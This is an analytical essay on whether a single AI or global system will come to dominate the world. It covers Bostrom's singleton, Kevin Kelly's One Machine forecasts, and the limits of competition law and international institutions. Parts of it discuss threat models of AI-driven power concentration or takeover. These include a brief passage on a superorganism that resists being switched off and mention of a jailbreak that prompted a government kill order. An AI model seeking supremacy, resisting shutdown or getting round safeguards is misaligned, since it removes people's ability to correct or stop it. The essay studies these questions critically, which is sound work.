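# Will one AI or one global system come to dominate, and could competition regulators or international institutions prevent it?

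## What it would mean for one system to dominate

Writers on AI have long disagreed about how many AI systems and centres of power the world will end up with. Some expect a single dominant system, which could be one AI or one global arrangement of machines, companies and governments that works as a unit. Others expect a multipolar outcome, a lasting world order in which several independent powers or AI systems check one another. Governments might affect the result through existing competition law, which restrains companies, and existing international institutions, through which states make commitments to one another.

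Suppose that thirty years from now the most powerful AI system in the world makes decisions that most people think are harmful. It dominates in the strongest sense if its customers can't switch to another system, no court can order its owner to change it, and no government can switch it off. If the owner is itself a government, other governments must also be unable to make that government stop. As long as any of these checks remains, somebody can still correct the system.

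### Five claims

Forecasts of domination often amount to much less than that. At least five claims go under the same description:

- The world's computers all connect to one another.
- One company supplies most of the AI that people use.
- People everywhere use the same AI model.
- One country leads the others in AI.
- One agency holds final authority over the whole world.

Connection has gone furthest. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet in 2026, or 76 per cent of the world's population, up from 74 per cent the year before. Two billion remain offline. In high-income countries 93 per cent of people are online, compared with only 32 per cent in low-income ones. So the claim is mostly true, and becoming more so. The technology writer Kevin Kelly calls all the world's connected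 computers, taken as a single planetary computer, the One Machine. But connection determines only who can reach whom, and even two hostile armies can use the same telephone network.

A few large firms share the AI market, and which one leads depends on the measure. OpenAI appears to lead by users. Its chatbot ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of December 2026, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Google reported a billion monthly users for its Gemini app in August, and Meta had reported more than a billion a month for its own assistant in autumn 2025. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* gives both figures but cautions that weekly and monthly counts are not directly comparable. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI by revenue, thanks to its business customers, according to a report that PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches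 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) relayed in July.

A company is also not the same thing as a model. A model is the trained program that produces the answers, and its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. One company can run several. In August 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans while Plus and Pro subscribers had GPT-5.6 Sol, as Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* reported. The reverse can happen too. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so ten thousand companies could compete fiercely while all of them ran copies of the same one. That world would have no dominant supplier and a great deal of sameness. (A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, may be open-weight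 or may stay on its developer's own computers.)

A country can lead in AI without being able to control what other countries do. Graylin and Rosenwasser (Lawfare, 2026) argue that the United States can regulate AI at home but cannot stop frontier AI from spreading through export controls. A larger lead might change this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that a state with a decisive advantage in superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could turn international relations from anarchy into hierarchy. In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (2025), Jebari and Adler explain that anarchy in this sense means only that no supreme authority can use force to settle disputes between states or make them obey the law, and does not imply chaos.

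By that definition the world is anarchic now, and the claim about final authority is false, though it could become true in several ways. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider an extreme case in which almost all global power ends up with a single country, a single company or even one person. In that case it hardly matters whether one calls the holder a monopolist or a government. In less extreme cases, some of the five claims can be true while others are false, so a forecaster who begins with the connected network needs a separate argument for each further step. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that anyone who fears concentrated power will leave people permanently powerless must explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

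### Bostrom's singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea of final authority its usual name, the "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses the word for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Its powers would include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and effectively controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

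To dominate, a system would need both supremacy and control. A state that ran everything within its borders would lack supremacy if another state were equally powerful. Control is a separate requirement, because a body that nobody could overthrow might still be unable to collect taxes or settle boundaries. Bostrom notes that even a world government would fall short if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth.

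Bostrom leaves open what form the agency takes. A world dictatorship could qualify, and so could a democratic world republic if no army, province or faction could break away from it or bring it down. They differ in who makes decisions within the singleton, voters or a ruler. A superintelligent machine would qualify if nobody else could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. People might hardly notice such a machine. Bostrom imagines one that enforces a few background conditions, such as security, while people go about their lives.

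The oddest candidate for a dominant system is a moral code, which has no ruler. Suppose the code tells its followers to give one another preferential treatment. This benefits them little while they are few, but as they multiply, outsiders lose more by staying out, and if followers can monitor each other well enough, pretending to join does not help. At some point even people who never cared for the code find it in their interest to adopt it, and it spreads to everyone. To count as dominant in Bostrom's sense, the code must be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour at the level of world society, which universal agreement on table manners would not do.

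In an email of November 1998, written while he was still looking for a good definition, Bostrom (1998) said that a singleton could contain one mind or many independent ones. He said the idea left a singleton's goals open, and that one possible goal was to let everybody pursue their own aims without coercion. In the later paper he says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues point out in *Singleton*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, that a singleton might obliterate civilisation on coming to power. Bostrom thinks all singletons share an ability to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, in which each party acts sensibly for itself and all of them end up worse off.

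This definition is so wide that Bostrom allows that if all advanced cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values, those values and the people who held them would together count as an "agency". This makes it hard to say what would show that a peaceful, like-minded world was not a singleton. Pablo, who created an entry on the subject for the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a more usable test, which is that humanity as a whole has to behave roughly like a coherent agent.

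The singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom calls this an open question but thinks the hypothesis is more likely true than not. He points to a historical trend towards larger political units, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states, and now regional alliances and multinational organisations. If the trend continued, it would end in a singleton. He also thinks some technologies could make a singleton easier to build, such as better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control and AI, though cryptography could hinder the kinds that rely on strong central control. A breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology might also give one agency what he later called a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to dominate the world. And people might come to want a singleton, especially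 after a catastrophe they blamed on poor coordination, much as the League of Nations and the United Nations came out of world wars.

The historical trend is weaker evidence than it looks. States absorbed chiefdoms, but the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now, largely because empires broke up. The latest steps in Bostrom's sequence also differ from the earlier ones, since a regional alliance does not usually have the authority over its member states that a state had over the chiefdoms it absorbed. States coordinate more than they used to, but no central authority governs them all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, scholars have gradually turned from world government to "global governance", a looser and less centralised way of doing similar work.

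The hypothesis gets more support from its long time frame, since it says only that a singleton will form "eventually", and from Bostrom's suggestion that a singleton might be perpetually stable because it could detect and prevent every internal challenge. As an illustration (the figures are not Bostrom's), suppose that each century carries a 5 per cent chance that a singleton forms, and that none ever dissolves. After *n* centuries the chance that one exists is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 40 per cent after ten centuries and 92 per cent after fifty. The reasoning fails if humanity dies out first, if singletons can fall, or if rival powers find an equally durable way of balancing one another. Even if it holds, it concerns the very long run. Someone can accept the singleton hypothesis and still doubt that any AI will dominate this century, or expect the eventual singleton to be a federation of democracies.

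### Integration and supremacy

It helps to ask how integrated a potentially dominant system is, meaning whether it acts on one set of decisions, and how supreme it is, meaning whether anyone can overrule it. Both are matters of degree, and a system can score high on one and low on the other.

The internet scores low on both. Tens of thousands of separately owned networks exchange traffic because they follow the same technical standards, but each owner decides what to build and whom to serve. Governments overrule the owners inside their borders by blocking sites or ordering shutdowns. If the remaining two billion people came online tomorrow, everyone would be connected, but each country would still have its own army, courts and taxes, so nobody would have final authority over the world. Conversely, a world dictatorship could rule people whom it kept offline.

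The dollar payment system is more centralised. Large dollar payments generally settle through the American banking system, so a bank in Jakarta or Dubai needs an account there, or a partner bank that has one, to make them. US officials can cut such a bank off, and the threat often makes foreign banks respect American sanctions. That gives a few officials in one country real power over people who never voted for their government. This power stops short of supremacy because those people can switch to other currencies, though not easily. After the United States and its allies froze much of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022, Russia moved a large part of its trade into yuan and roubles.

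A dominant search engine is clearly integrated, since one company decides how to rank the results, but a court can still overrule that company. Google handled about 90 per cent of US search queries for years, according to the Department of Justice. In August 2024 a federal judge found that Google had unlawfully monopolised two markets, and in September 2025 he banned exclusive contracts for distributing its search engine and ordered it to share certain data with competitors. He refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) recounts. The correction has been slow. The Justice Department sued in October 2020, and six years later Koenig's *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (2026) reported that the judge was worried that preparations for the remedies were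 dragging on. The appeal is due for argument in January 2027, according to Perlman's *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (2026). A system that improves much faster than a court can act may be supreme in practice while the case lasts.

A single model that answers a billion people is harder to classify. ChatGPT's default model is already close to this. Every user talks to a copy with the same parameters, so a mistaken belief or a political slant in one copy is likely to appear in the others, and the company can change them all with one update. But although one company controls the model, its copies do not carry out a common plan, at least in ordinary use. One copy may help a landlord draft an eviction notice while another helps the tenant contest it.

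A recent case shows that the US government can overrule an AI company. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The stated reason, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, was a possible "jailbreak", a way round the models' safeguards against misuse in hacking. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everybody. Officials had earlier asked the company to pause the release and been refused, according to an official quoted by Axios and cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, so the case illustrates the difference between influence and authority. In contrast, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6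 when the government asked, CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported.

So the company was not supreme, and the government had authority only over an American company, where its word may not have been final. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that Anthropic chose to work with officials, who lifted the controls on 30 June, instead of challenging them in court. A Chinese laboratory could have ignored the same letter. If the models had been open-weight, the order would have come too late for every copy that people had already downloaded. The models would then have been very hard to recall, but that would not have put them in charge of anything. This is why Bostrom's second power, control over the domain, has to accompany the first.

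A treaty with enforcement, by contrast, may be strong on one subject and absent from all others. Its members follow common rules on that subject, and whether they can leave matters most. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Jebari and Adler summarise the political scientist Alexander Wendt's view that only a world state could prevent states from opting out. They also describe a proposal by Daniel Deudney, another theorist of international relations, for an institution that would require several separate authorities to agree before weapons of mass destruction could be used. It would have no single ruler, yet even the strongest states would depend on it for their security. If it worked, nobody could overrule it on nuclear weapons. It would end anarchy in the area where anarchy is most dangerous, but it would leave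 taxes, territory and most other matters to its members, so it probably falls short of a singleton.

### Which claims the two tools reach

Antitrust law, known in most countries as competition law, limits what companies may do to gain or keep market power. It also restricts agreements between competitors and lets officials review and block mergers. A seller has market power when it can raise prices or worsen terms without losing so many customers that the change becomes unprofitable. Having a billion users does not prove market power, since they might all leave for a rival if the price rose. MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports that the judge in Google's case did find market power, saying the company had charged "supracompetitive prices" for text advertisements beside search results. In the United States, having a monopoly is legal, but getting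 or keeping one by shutting others out is an offence called monopolisation.

All of this concerns the claim that one company supplies most AI. It assumes a state can make the company obey, so it works only while the company is not supreme. It does nothing about a country that leads the rest, because no court can order the United States to share its data with China.

International institutions are bodies that states set up by agreement to make rules, settle disputes or run something in common. The 194 member states of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), for example, use it to coordinate radio frequencies and satellite orbits and to agree on technical standards. Such institutions bear on the claims about national leadership and final authority. They could make a final authority either less or more likely, because an institution strong enough to restrain the leading state would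 itself be closer to being an agency that nobody can overrule. Neither competition regulators nor international institutions are well suited to dealing with dominance by a single model. If people everywhere relied on one open-weight model, there might be no seller with market power to restrain and no government in control of it to bargain with, but a flaw in the model would still affect all of them.

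## Kevin Kelly's forecasts of a single planetary machine

From 2005 to 2014, Kevin Kelly argued that the world's networked computers were turning into a single machine and, in the strongest version of his forecast, a planetary mind. Kelly helped launch the technology magazine *Wired* in 1993 and was its executive editor until 1999. His book *Out of Control* (1994) describes beehives and other systems in which order arises with nobody in charge, and he came to see the world's computers in the same way. By 2026 he thought a swarm of small AIs was more likely than one huge one.

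### One machine behind every screen

In *We Are the Web*, Kelly (2005) argued that the web was becoming the operating system of a planet-sized computer, which he called the Machine. It included the internet, every chip and device that communicated through it, and the billions of people who used them. Each phone or laptop was only a window into the Machine. He compared a billion PCs to transistors, web pages to neurons, and the links between pages to synapses. He counted about a trillion links, a hundredth of the number of synapses in a human brain, but noted that brains, unlike the Machine, do not double in size every few years.

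Kelly expected people to teach the Machine by using it. Labelling a photograph online taught it to connect a word with an image, and clicking on a link taught it what mattered. He cited the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who had come to believe that the first real AI would emerge from this global network rather than from a stand-alone supercomputer.

In a 2007 talk on the next 5,000 days of the web, Kelly called the planetary machine the One Machine. He predicted that portable computers would have no storage of their own because the machine would hold everything, and conceded that this was in some ways a return to centralised computing. He forecast that by 2040 the machine would have more processing power than all of humanity. He repeated the forecast in *Infoporn* (2008), where he wrote that people were heading for a "singular destiny" as parts of one vast computer.

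That forecast is inconsistent with Kelly's own growth figure. In the talk, he put the machine of 2007 at roughly one human brain and the machine of 2040 at six billion, which would take about 32 doublings in 33 years, or nearly one a year. Yet in 2008 he put the machine's growth at close to 66 per cent a year. At that rate, it would equal about 18 million brains by 2040, some 300 times too few. Comparing transistors with neurons is also imprecise, and a machine with the raw power of six billion brains would not necessarily think.

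The idea is older than the web. In the 1930s the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a World Brain, in effect a permanent encyclopaedia for the whole planet. The French priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin wrote of a noosphere, a layer of human thought around the earth. Kelly (2014), in *Technium Unbound*, distinguished his own idea from both. He thought Wells had described something close to the web itself, and Teilhard only the human part.

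### The hypothesis of 2008

Kelly knew that most people took the planetary superorganism for a metaphor or mysticism. In *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism* (2008) he tried to turn it into a claim that evidence could refute. He claimed that all the computing devices connected online form "a superorganism of computation with its own emergent behaviors". A superorganism is a whole made of parts that live fairly independently but show collective behaviour. A bee feeds itself and flies alone, for example, but it takes the colony to keep the hive at the right temperature. Such behaviour is emergent because no part shows it by itself. Kelly calls the emerging superorganism of computers the One Machine. Each computer can work alone, but he thinks the collective is smarter than any of them.

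Kelly divides the claim into four levels, which he also regards as stages of growth. Level I is a manufactured superorganism, and he thinks very few people would deny that one exists. It has a clear boundary, since a device is inside whenever it is communicating with the others. A laptop on a plane is outside until it lands and connects wirelessly. Kelly also sees something like a metabolism in the machine, noting that living cells use between 1 and 10 watts per kilogram and that the most efficient common servers of 2005 used 11. He predicted that the machine would keep growing, that its data flows would follow the daily rhythm of use, and that its energy use per kilogram would approach that of a living thing. The comparison of watts proves little, because a two-kilogram laptop that draws 20 watts falls within the range for living cells.

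An autonomous superorganism, Level II, would show at least some ability to repair, defend, maintain or improve itself, or to control its own goals. Kelly says these traits all involve the emergence of a self. His evidence includes distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which someone secretly takes over many computers and makes them all call one target until it fails. He also cites a change in the statistics of network traffic, feedback in the rules that govern it, and daily rhythms that resemble a heartbeat. He rated the machine's autonomy as low, and predicted that the next decade would bring more of these traffic patterns, more stabilising feedback and more autonomous traffic management.

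Kelly's standard for Level III, the autonomous and smart superorganism, was a rat, which is clever but, he presumed, not very self-aware. A clever animal looks for energy, hoards resources and resists attempts to kill it. Kelly saw the same behaviour in the big cloud-computing companies, which he collectively called "el Goog". He said that Google had learned to spell by watching people who could, and that Amazon had learned to anticipate what its customers would read. In his account, el Goog sought cheap energy, and it also hired clever people and took in money, which made it smarter and so attracted more people and money. One test of its success would be whether it became everybody's bank. Kelly predicted that it would learn more languages, answer more questions, handle more money and become harder to turn off.

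Kelly does not claim to have real evidence for Level IV, a conscious superorganism, but he suggests where to look. In 2002, researchers examined some 300 million packets (the small bundles in which data cross the internet) and could not explain about 5 per cent of the malformed ones. Kelly wonders whether an unexplained packet might be a signal the machine had made for itself, though the lack of an explanation is not evidence that it was. He predicts that a conscious machine would develop a map of itself and a sense of what lies outside it. Six years later he and the neuroscientist David Eagleman were still asking what would convince a sceptic, and he told his audience that they had no answer.

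Kelly addresses who controls the machine more directly in two asides in the same essay. He writes that no corporation or nation owns it "(yet)" and that humans do not really govern it. He also writes that Google dominates its user interface "at the moment". Neither remark depends on the four levels, because a machine could reach Level III with thousands of owners who disagree, and one company could control what everybody sees on a machine that had not passed Level I.

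### One market and one government

In 2008, Kelly guessed that the One Machine had already passed through the first two levels and was entering the third. In his Long Now Foundation talk of November 2014, he placed it lower, just above the manufactured level, and compared it to a planet-sized mushroom that might have some autonomy but was not necessarily smart. The lower estimate is odd, because the machine had grown enormously in those six years. Kelly had described the phases as soft and blurred, so it is hard to say what observation would show which level the machine had reached.

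In the talk, Kelly also widened the subject from computers to the technium, his word for all technologies as a web in which each depends on others. His example was the designer Thomas Thwaites, who tried to build a toaster from raw materials, smelting the copper in his backyard. The toaster worked for thirty seconds and cost about two thousand dollars, compared with thirty dollars in a shop. Kelly called the technium, humanity and living nature together the "holos", and said that it would need new economics and new governance. In his view, a single economy and market had already replaced national economies.

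Kelly also called one world government inevitable. He argued that any twelve-year-old would say the same, and that problems such as climate change require planetary solutions. He thought the United Nations and the World Bank were moving in the right direction but pointed out that neither had ever asked for his vote. He hoped that ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses, might teach people how to govern other things globally. Somebody would also have to choose who makes the decisions, and he admitted that nobody knows how to run a representative democracy for nine billion people.

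This is the weakest step in the forecast. States have so far dealt with climate change by treaty, and the world's need for a common climate policy does not mean it will get a common government. Kelly gave no date or mechanism, whereas Bostrom at least tied his singleton to particular technologies and a historical trend. Thwaites's toaster doesn't support this step either. It shows that no one can make much alone, but its thirty-dollar rivals came from suppliers who dealt with one another through contracts, with no common authority over them all.

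### How the dated predictions turned out

Kelly deserves credit for attaching dates to many of his claims. The table lists the main ones from the texts above and one from an article he published in *Wired* in October 2014.

| Prediction | Made in | For | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions of miles of optical fibre and billions of chips in everyday products | 2005 | 2015 | Right. The manufacturer Corning alone had sold a billion kilometres of fibre by 2017. |
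| The system as a whole never goes quiet | 2005 | 2015 | Right, although governments cut off whole countries, as Egypt's did in January 2011. |
| The same question does not always get the same answer | 2005 | 2015 | Right. Google began to personalise everybody's search results in 2009. |
| Many people do not feel like themselves when cut off from the Machine | 2005 | 2015 | Plausible, but "many" is too vague to score. |
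| Desktop operating systems are largely irrelevant and the web is the only system worth writing software for | 2005 | 2015 | Mostly wrong. Much software moved into the browser, but Windows still ran most desktop computers, and developers wrote phone apps for Apple's and Google's own systems. |
| Audiences become participants who upload more than they download | 2005 | 2015 | Wrong. Netflix alone accounted for more than a third of peak-time downloads in North America. |
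| An immune system eliminates viruses and attacks the moment they start | 2005 | 2015 | Wrong. |
| Internet traffic shows more scale-invariant patterns | 2008 | 2018 | No clear sign of it in measurements up to 2014. |
| Google's main product is AI, not search | 2014 | 2024 | Wrong by revenue. Search advertising still brought in more than half of its parent company's income. |
| The machine has more processing power than all human brains | 2007 | 2040 | Open. |

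Kelly's forecasts of the machine's size and reach did well, but his forecasts that it would look after itself did badly. His prediction of an immune system is the clearest example. Fontugne, Abry and colleagues (2017), in *Scaling in Internet Traffic*, analysed recordings from a network that connects Japanese universities and research institutes to the internet. They found significant anomalies on almost every day between 2001 and 2014. Some were harmless research probes, but others were worms and floods of hostile traffic. At its peak, the Sasser worm accounted for 68 per cent of packets. In 2014 Kelly still described internet immunology as an idea to try. In October 2026 he again predicted that people would grow some equivalent of an immune system, this time for AIs.

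Kelly's failed prediction about operating systems matters for control. People can now reach the same messages and files from any device, much as he foresaw. But a developer usually has to satisfy Apple or Google to put an app on a phone, so those companies have some control over how people reach the machine.

He also said in 2014 that AI would arise at the level of the superorganism and not in a stand-alone machine or company. He was half right, because today's language models learned largely from text that millions of people had put on the web for other reasons, which is close to what he meant when he said that users were teaching the Machine. But the models belonged to particular companies, which trained them in their own data centres.

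### Traffic, markets and the missing self

None of Kelly's successful predictions depends on the machine having a self. The network could have grown to any size and still been many people and firms using shared equipment for their own purposes. Kelly's evidence for something more is mainly a set of patterns that appear only in the network as a whole, and the traffic statistics are the most precise of these.

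Telephone calls arrive more or less independently, in a Poisson pattern, so their ups and downs soon even out when one counts them over longer periods. Internet traffic stays uneven, and its bursts look much the same whether one counts packets by the second or by the hour. Engineers call this property scale invariance and measure it with the Hurst parameter, H. When one averages traffic over periods *m* times as long, the variance is proportional to *m*²ᴴ⁻². Averaging over periods 100 times as long therefore cuts the variance 100-fold for independent arrivals, where H is 0.5, but only about 2.5-fold if H is 0.9.

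Kelly thought the shift from the first pattern to the second might be evidence of greater autonomy, though he warned against making too much of it. The standard explanation requires no coordination. Most transfers over the internet are small and a few are enormous. If thousands of people independently start and stop transfers of such unequal sizes, their combined traffic will be bursty over long periods, because each enormous transfer keeps a line busy for a long time. The theory gives the formula H = (3 − α)/2, where α describes how quickly very large transfers become rare. An α of 1.2 gives an H of 0.9.

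Fontugne and colleagues tested this on 1,176 fifteen-minute recordings, taken in the first week of every month for 14 years. They split the packets into 16 groups by sender and took the median across the groups, so that one abnormal sender could not distort the result. Over periods longer than about half a second, H was around 0.86 before a 2006 upgrade of the link and around 0.94 after it. The sizes of the transfers predicted H closely. The researchers concluded that the scaling had not changed significantly in 14 years, even though internet use had changed a great deal. The study covers only one network and six of the ten years in Kelly's prediction. Even an increase in H would not have been evidence of a self, because H reflects the sizes of the files being transferred.

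The heartbeat has a similar explanation. Traffic rises and falls each day because people sleep. In a three-day recording from 2013, the researchers also found a 24-hour cycle in the scaling statistics. They traced it largely to one experiment that probed the internet for outages, mostly during the night in Japan.

Feedback is a better argument, because it is how organisms regulate themselves. Under the set of rules called TCP, a computer checks that its packets have arrived and adjusts its sending rate accordingly. TCP carried about 95 per cent of internet data when Smith (2008) reviewed the research in *The Dynamics of Internet Traffic*. Smith, whom Kelly cites, regards the internet as both an engineered system that depends on the details of its rules and a large self-organised one, which seems right. But motorway traffic is also self-organised, in that drivers respond to the cars ahead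 and jams travel backwards in waves that no driver intends, and nobody would say that a motorway wants anything.

Kelly also cites the financial markets as evidence. His 2008 essay includes a chart of share prices around the world falling together that October, as if they were one organism responding to a signal. In the 2014 talk he added the flash crash of May 2010, in which American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and said that no one had ever explained it. But US regulators had published an explanation that September, in which a fund's automated program sold a very large number of futures contracts without regard to price, and high-speed traders passed them rapidly among themselves. Markets move together because traders hear the same news, own the same assets and watch one another's prices. This makes markets fragile, and it is a good reason to worry about many firms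 relying on the same AI. But nearly everyone lost money in October 2008, which is hard to interpret as one agent pursuing a goal.

The case for Level III depends on using one name, "el Goog", for competing companies. Google and Amazon did look for energy, money and talent, but each tried to keep them from the other. A biologist would count two animals fighting over food as separate animals. Worker bees usually leave no offspring of their own and may die defending the colony, but Microsoft has made no comparable sacrifice for Google. El Goog also did not become everybody's bank, and Google dropped its plans for bank accounts in 2021. Nor has el Goog clearly become harder to turn off, as Anthropic showed when it shut down its newest models in June 2026.

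### Networks with borders

Kelly says that at Level I, activity in one part of the machine can be sensed across all of it, forming a unified whole. National firewalls are evidence against this. China blocks Google, Facebook and many other foreign services, and hundreds of millions of its people use domestic ones instead. Most North Koreans with any access can reach only a closed national network. When Iran's government cut most of the population off from the global internet for about a week in November 2019, many domestic services kept working because the state had built a national network for the purpose. In the same year, Russia passed a law meant to let its network run in isolation. AI has divided along some of the same borders. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, where people use Chinese models.

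Despite these divisions, the networks remain connected. Chinese factories still exchange data with foreign customers, and people get round the blocks. But countries decide for themselves whether to stay connected, and they spy on one another. Organs do neither, which weakens the reply Kelly could make that organisms also have membranes and separate parts. In the 2014 talk, Kelly complained that China and the United States were breaking into each other's computers with no agreed rules. He presented this as a problem for the superorganism to solve, but it is also a reason to doubt that a superorganism exists, at least in any sense that includes a common will.

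Kelly also said in the talk that when a superorganism dies, its parts die too. Iran's network fails that test because it kept running on its own, though it was worse off.

### From one machine to many AIs

Two weeks before the Long Now talk, Kelly had published a different forecast in *Wired*. He wrote that the future of AI was likely to belong to "an oligarchy of two or three" large commercial intelligences. *Our machine masters*, a New York Times column reprinted in Business Standard, quoted the line at the time. Kelly reasoned that an AI gets smarter as more people use it and attracts more users as it gets smarter, so a company that already has users outgrows any newcomer. Whether real markets behave this way is a question for economists. Unlike the One Machine, an oligarchy has identifiable owners. It is also closer to what happened, since a few companies now lead the market for AI.

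In the same article, Kelly expected nearly all the AI that people encountered over the next ten years to be narrow and specialised. That is hard to reconcile with an oligarchy of general-purpose systems, and by 2024 hundreds of millions of people were using general-purpose chatbots.

During the same period, Kelly was developing a reason to expect many kinds of AI. Kelly (2015), in *Call Them Artificial Aliens*, described human intelligence as a "society of intelligences" that occupies a small corner of what is possible. Kelly (2017) argued that intelligence is not a single dimension or a ladder, since people can't rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla in the correct order. It follows that no AI has to be the best at everything, which leaves room for many kinds, but one could still dominate. A system could have a worse memory for buried nuts than a squirrel and still beat every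 rival at programming, persuasion and weapons design, the abilities that would matter in a struggle for control.

By 2025 monopoly had become a central worry for Kelly. In *Public Intelligence* (2025), a post on his blog The Technium, he writes that AI has "a very natural tendency" to come under a near monopoly, probably a corporate one, because of the same loop. His alternative is a public intelligence fifty years from now, an AI made of other AIs, much as the internet is a network of networks. Anyone could join without permission, nobody would own the whole, and users would pay for what they consumed, as they do for internet access. It would learn from all the world's books and documents in every language, and from billions of sensors in farms, rivers and cities.

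Kelly acknowledges that nothing like this exists. It would need new methods for spreading one computation across phones and data centres, and for updating models continuously without exposing anyone's data. It would also need a common protocol, trials by more than fifty universities, and a new legal category for an AI commons. He suggests that small, technically advanced countries such as Estonia and New Zealand try it first. He thinks the choice will otherwise be between corporate and national intelligences.

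A federated system could still have a central point of control. In Kelly's design, software decides which of thousands of AIs should handle each question, and most people see only one interface. Whoever ran that software could favour some AIs and send few questions to others. Google had similar power in 2008, when it dominated the interface to a machine it did not own. An open protocol makes such a position easier to challenge, but email has an open protocol too, and a few large providers handle most of it. In *Arguments in Favor of AI Fair Use*, Kelly has since allowed for more than one public intelligence, which would at least give people an alternative.

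His essay *Swarm Intelligence* (October 2026) describes a world fifty years ahead that he considers more likely than the usual picture of one huge AI. In it, countless small AIs, some no smarter than an insect and others brilliant at mathematics, run in vehicles, buildings and tools, and depend on one another like the species of a coral reef. Kelly expects that no company or government will be able to control the whole swarm, though some may control critical protocols or bottlenecks. A company that every AI depended on for chips or proof of identity, for example, might have a great deal of power over the swarm without running it.

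He also lists dangers. If the parts are too tightly connected the swarm seizes up, and if they are too loosely connected it flies apart, so a sudden collapse becomes a major risk. When an interaction among many AIs does harm, there may be nobody to blame. Kelly would manage such a system as a gardener does, with fences, permissions and constant small interventions, because nobody will understand all of it. (Whether many AIs would really remain many is a question that research on groups of AIs has begun to test.)

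As in his earlier work, Kelly calls the result a superorganism, expects it to behave in ways that none of its parts do, and thinks nobody will be in charge of it. According to Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly rereads his big weird book from 1994*, he reread *Out of Control* in 2026 and concluded that it held up, with neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, as the prime example of a decentralised system. That description fits the inside of a neural network, where no single unit is in charge, but one company can own the entire network and change it overnight.

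Kelly has changed his view of where the computing happens and who owns it. In 2007 he predicted that handheld devices would only be windows onto the web, and that no data would live outside it. In 2026 he wants his device to hold an AI of his own, trained on his own life. He also no longer treats unity as inevitable. He expected the One Machine to arrive whatever anybody did, but the public intelligence needs political will and inventions that nobody has made yet.

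### An AI of one's own

Kelly makes the case for personal AI in *Most Improbable Agent of You* (October 2026). He accepts that the surest way to make AI smarter today is to make it bigger, which takes data centres that only a few organisations can afford, so he thinks AI is now probably the most centralised it will ever be. Better methods have been roughly halving the computing needed for a given capability every eight months. At that rate, three years would bring 4.5 halvings, and a task that needs about 23 chips today would need only one.

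Cheaper hardware adds to this, and Kelly estimates that the two together halve the cost every six to seven months. The cost would then fall 35-fold to 64-fold over three years, and about 145,000-fold to a million-fold over ten. If a model cost a billion dollars to train today (an illustrative figure), training its equal in 2036 would cost between $1,000 and $7,000. His claim that an individual will be able to afford this within about a decade therefore follows if both trends continue for ten years and the savings apply equally to training and running a model. A phone would also need enough memory to hold the model, which faster methods alone do not provide.

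Kelly also argues that the human brain runs on about 25 watts and that the world's roughly 8 billion brains have no centre. This shows that a capable mind can be small, but it is less reassuring about whether power will stay dispersed. Human intelligence stays spread out partly because nobody can buy a bigger brain. A rich person can hire more people, but they have interests of their own and may refuse or resign, whereas a company that wants more from its AI can build another data centre.

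The main objection begins with an observation by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety. In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), he notes that the computers of the 1970s were becoming smaller and cheaper, while AIs are becoming bigger and moving into ever larger data centres. Improvements in method also help the companies with those data centres, not only people running AI at home. Suppose a data centre has a million times the computing power of a home machine. A new method that makes both 23 times as effective leaves that ratio unchanged. If the company also increases its hardware tenfold while the household only doubles its own, the ratio rises to five million, even though the household's AI has improved too.

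Like Kelly, Barak thinks that no party should have a monopoly on intelligence. He fears that power will concentrate by default, in a few organisations or in the AI itself, but says that scaling does not determine the social outcome and that people can choose to give up some efficiency for autonomy. They disagree about how much the technology will distribute power on its own. Kelly expects the giant data centres to be a passing phase, whereas Barak thinks that people will have to build that distribution in deliberately.

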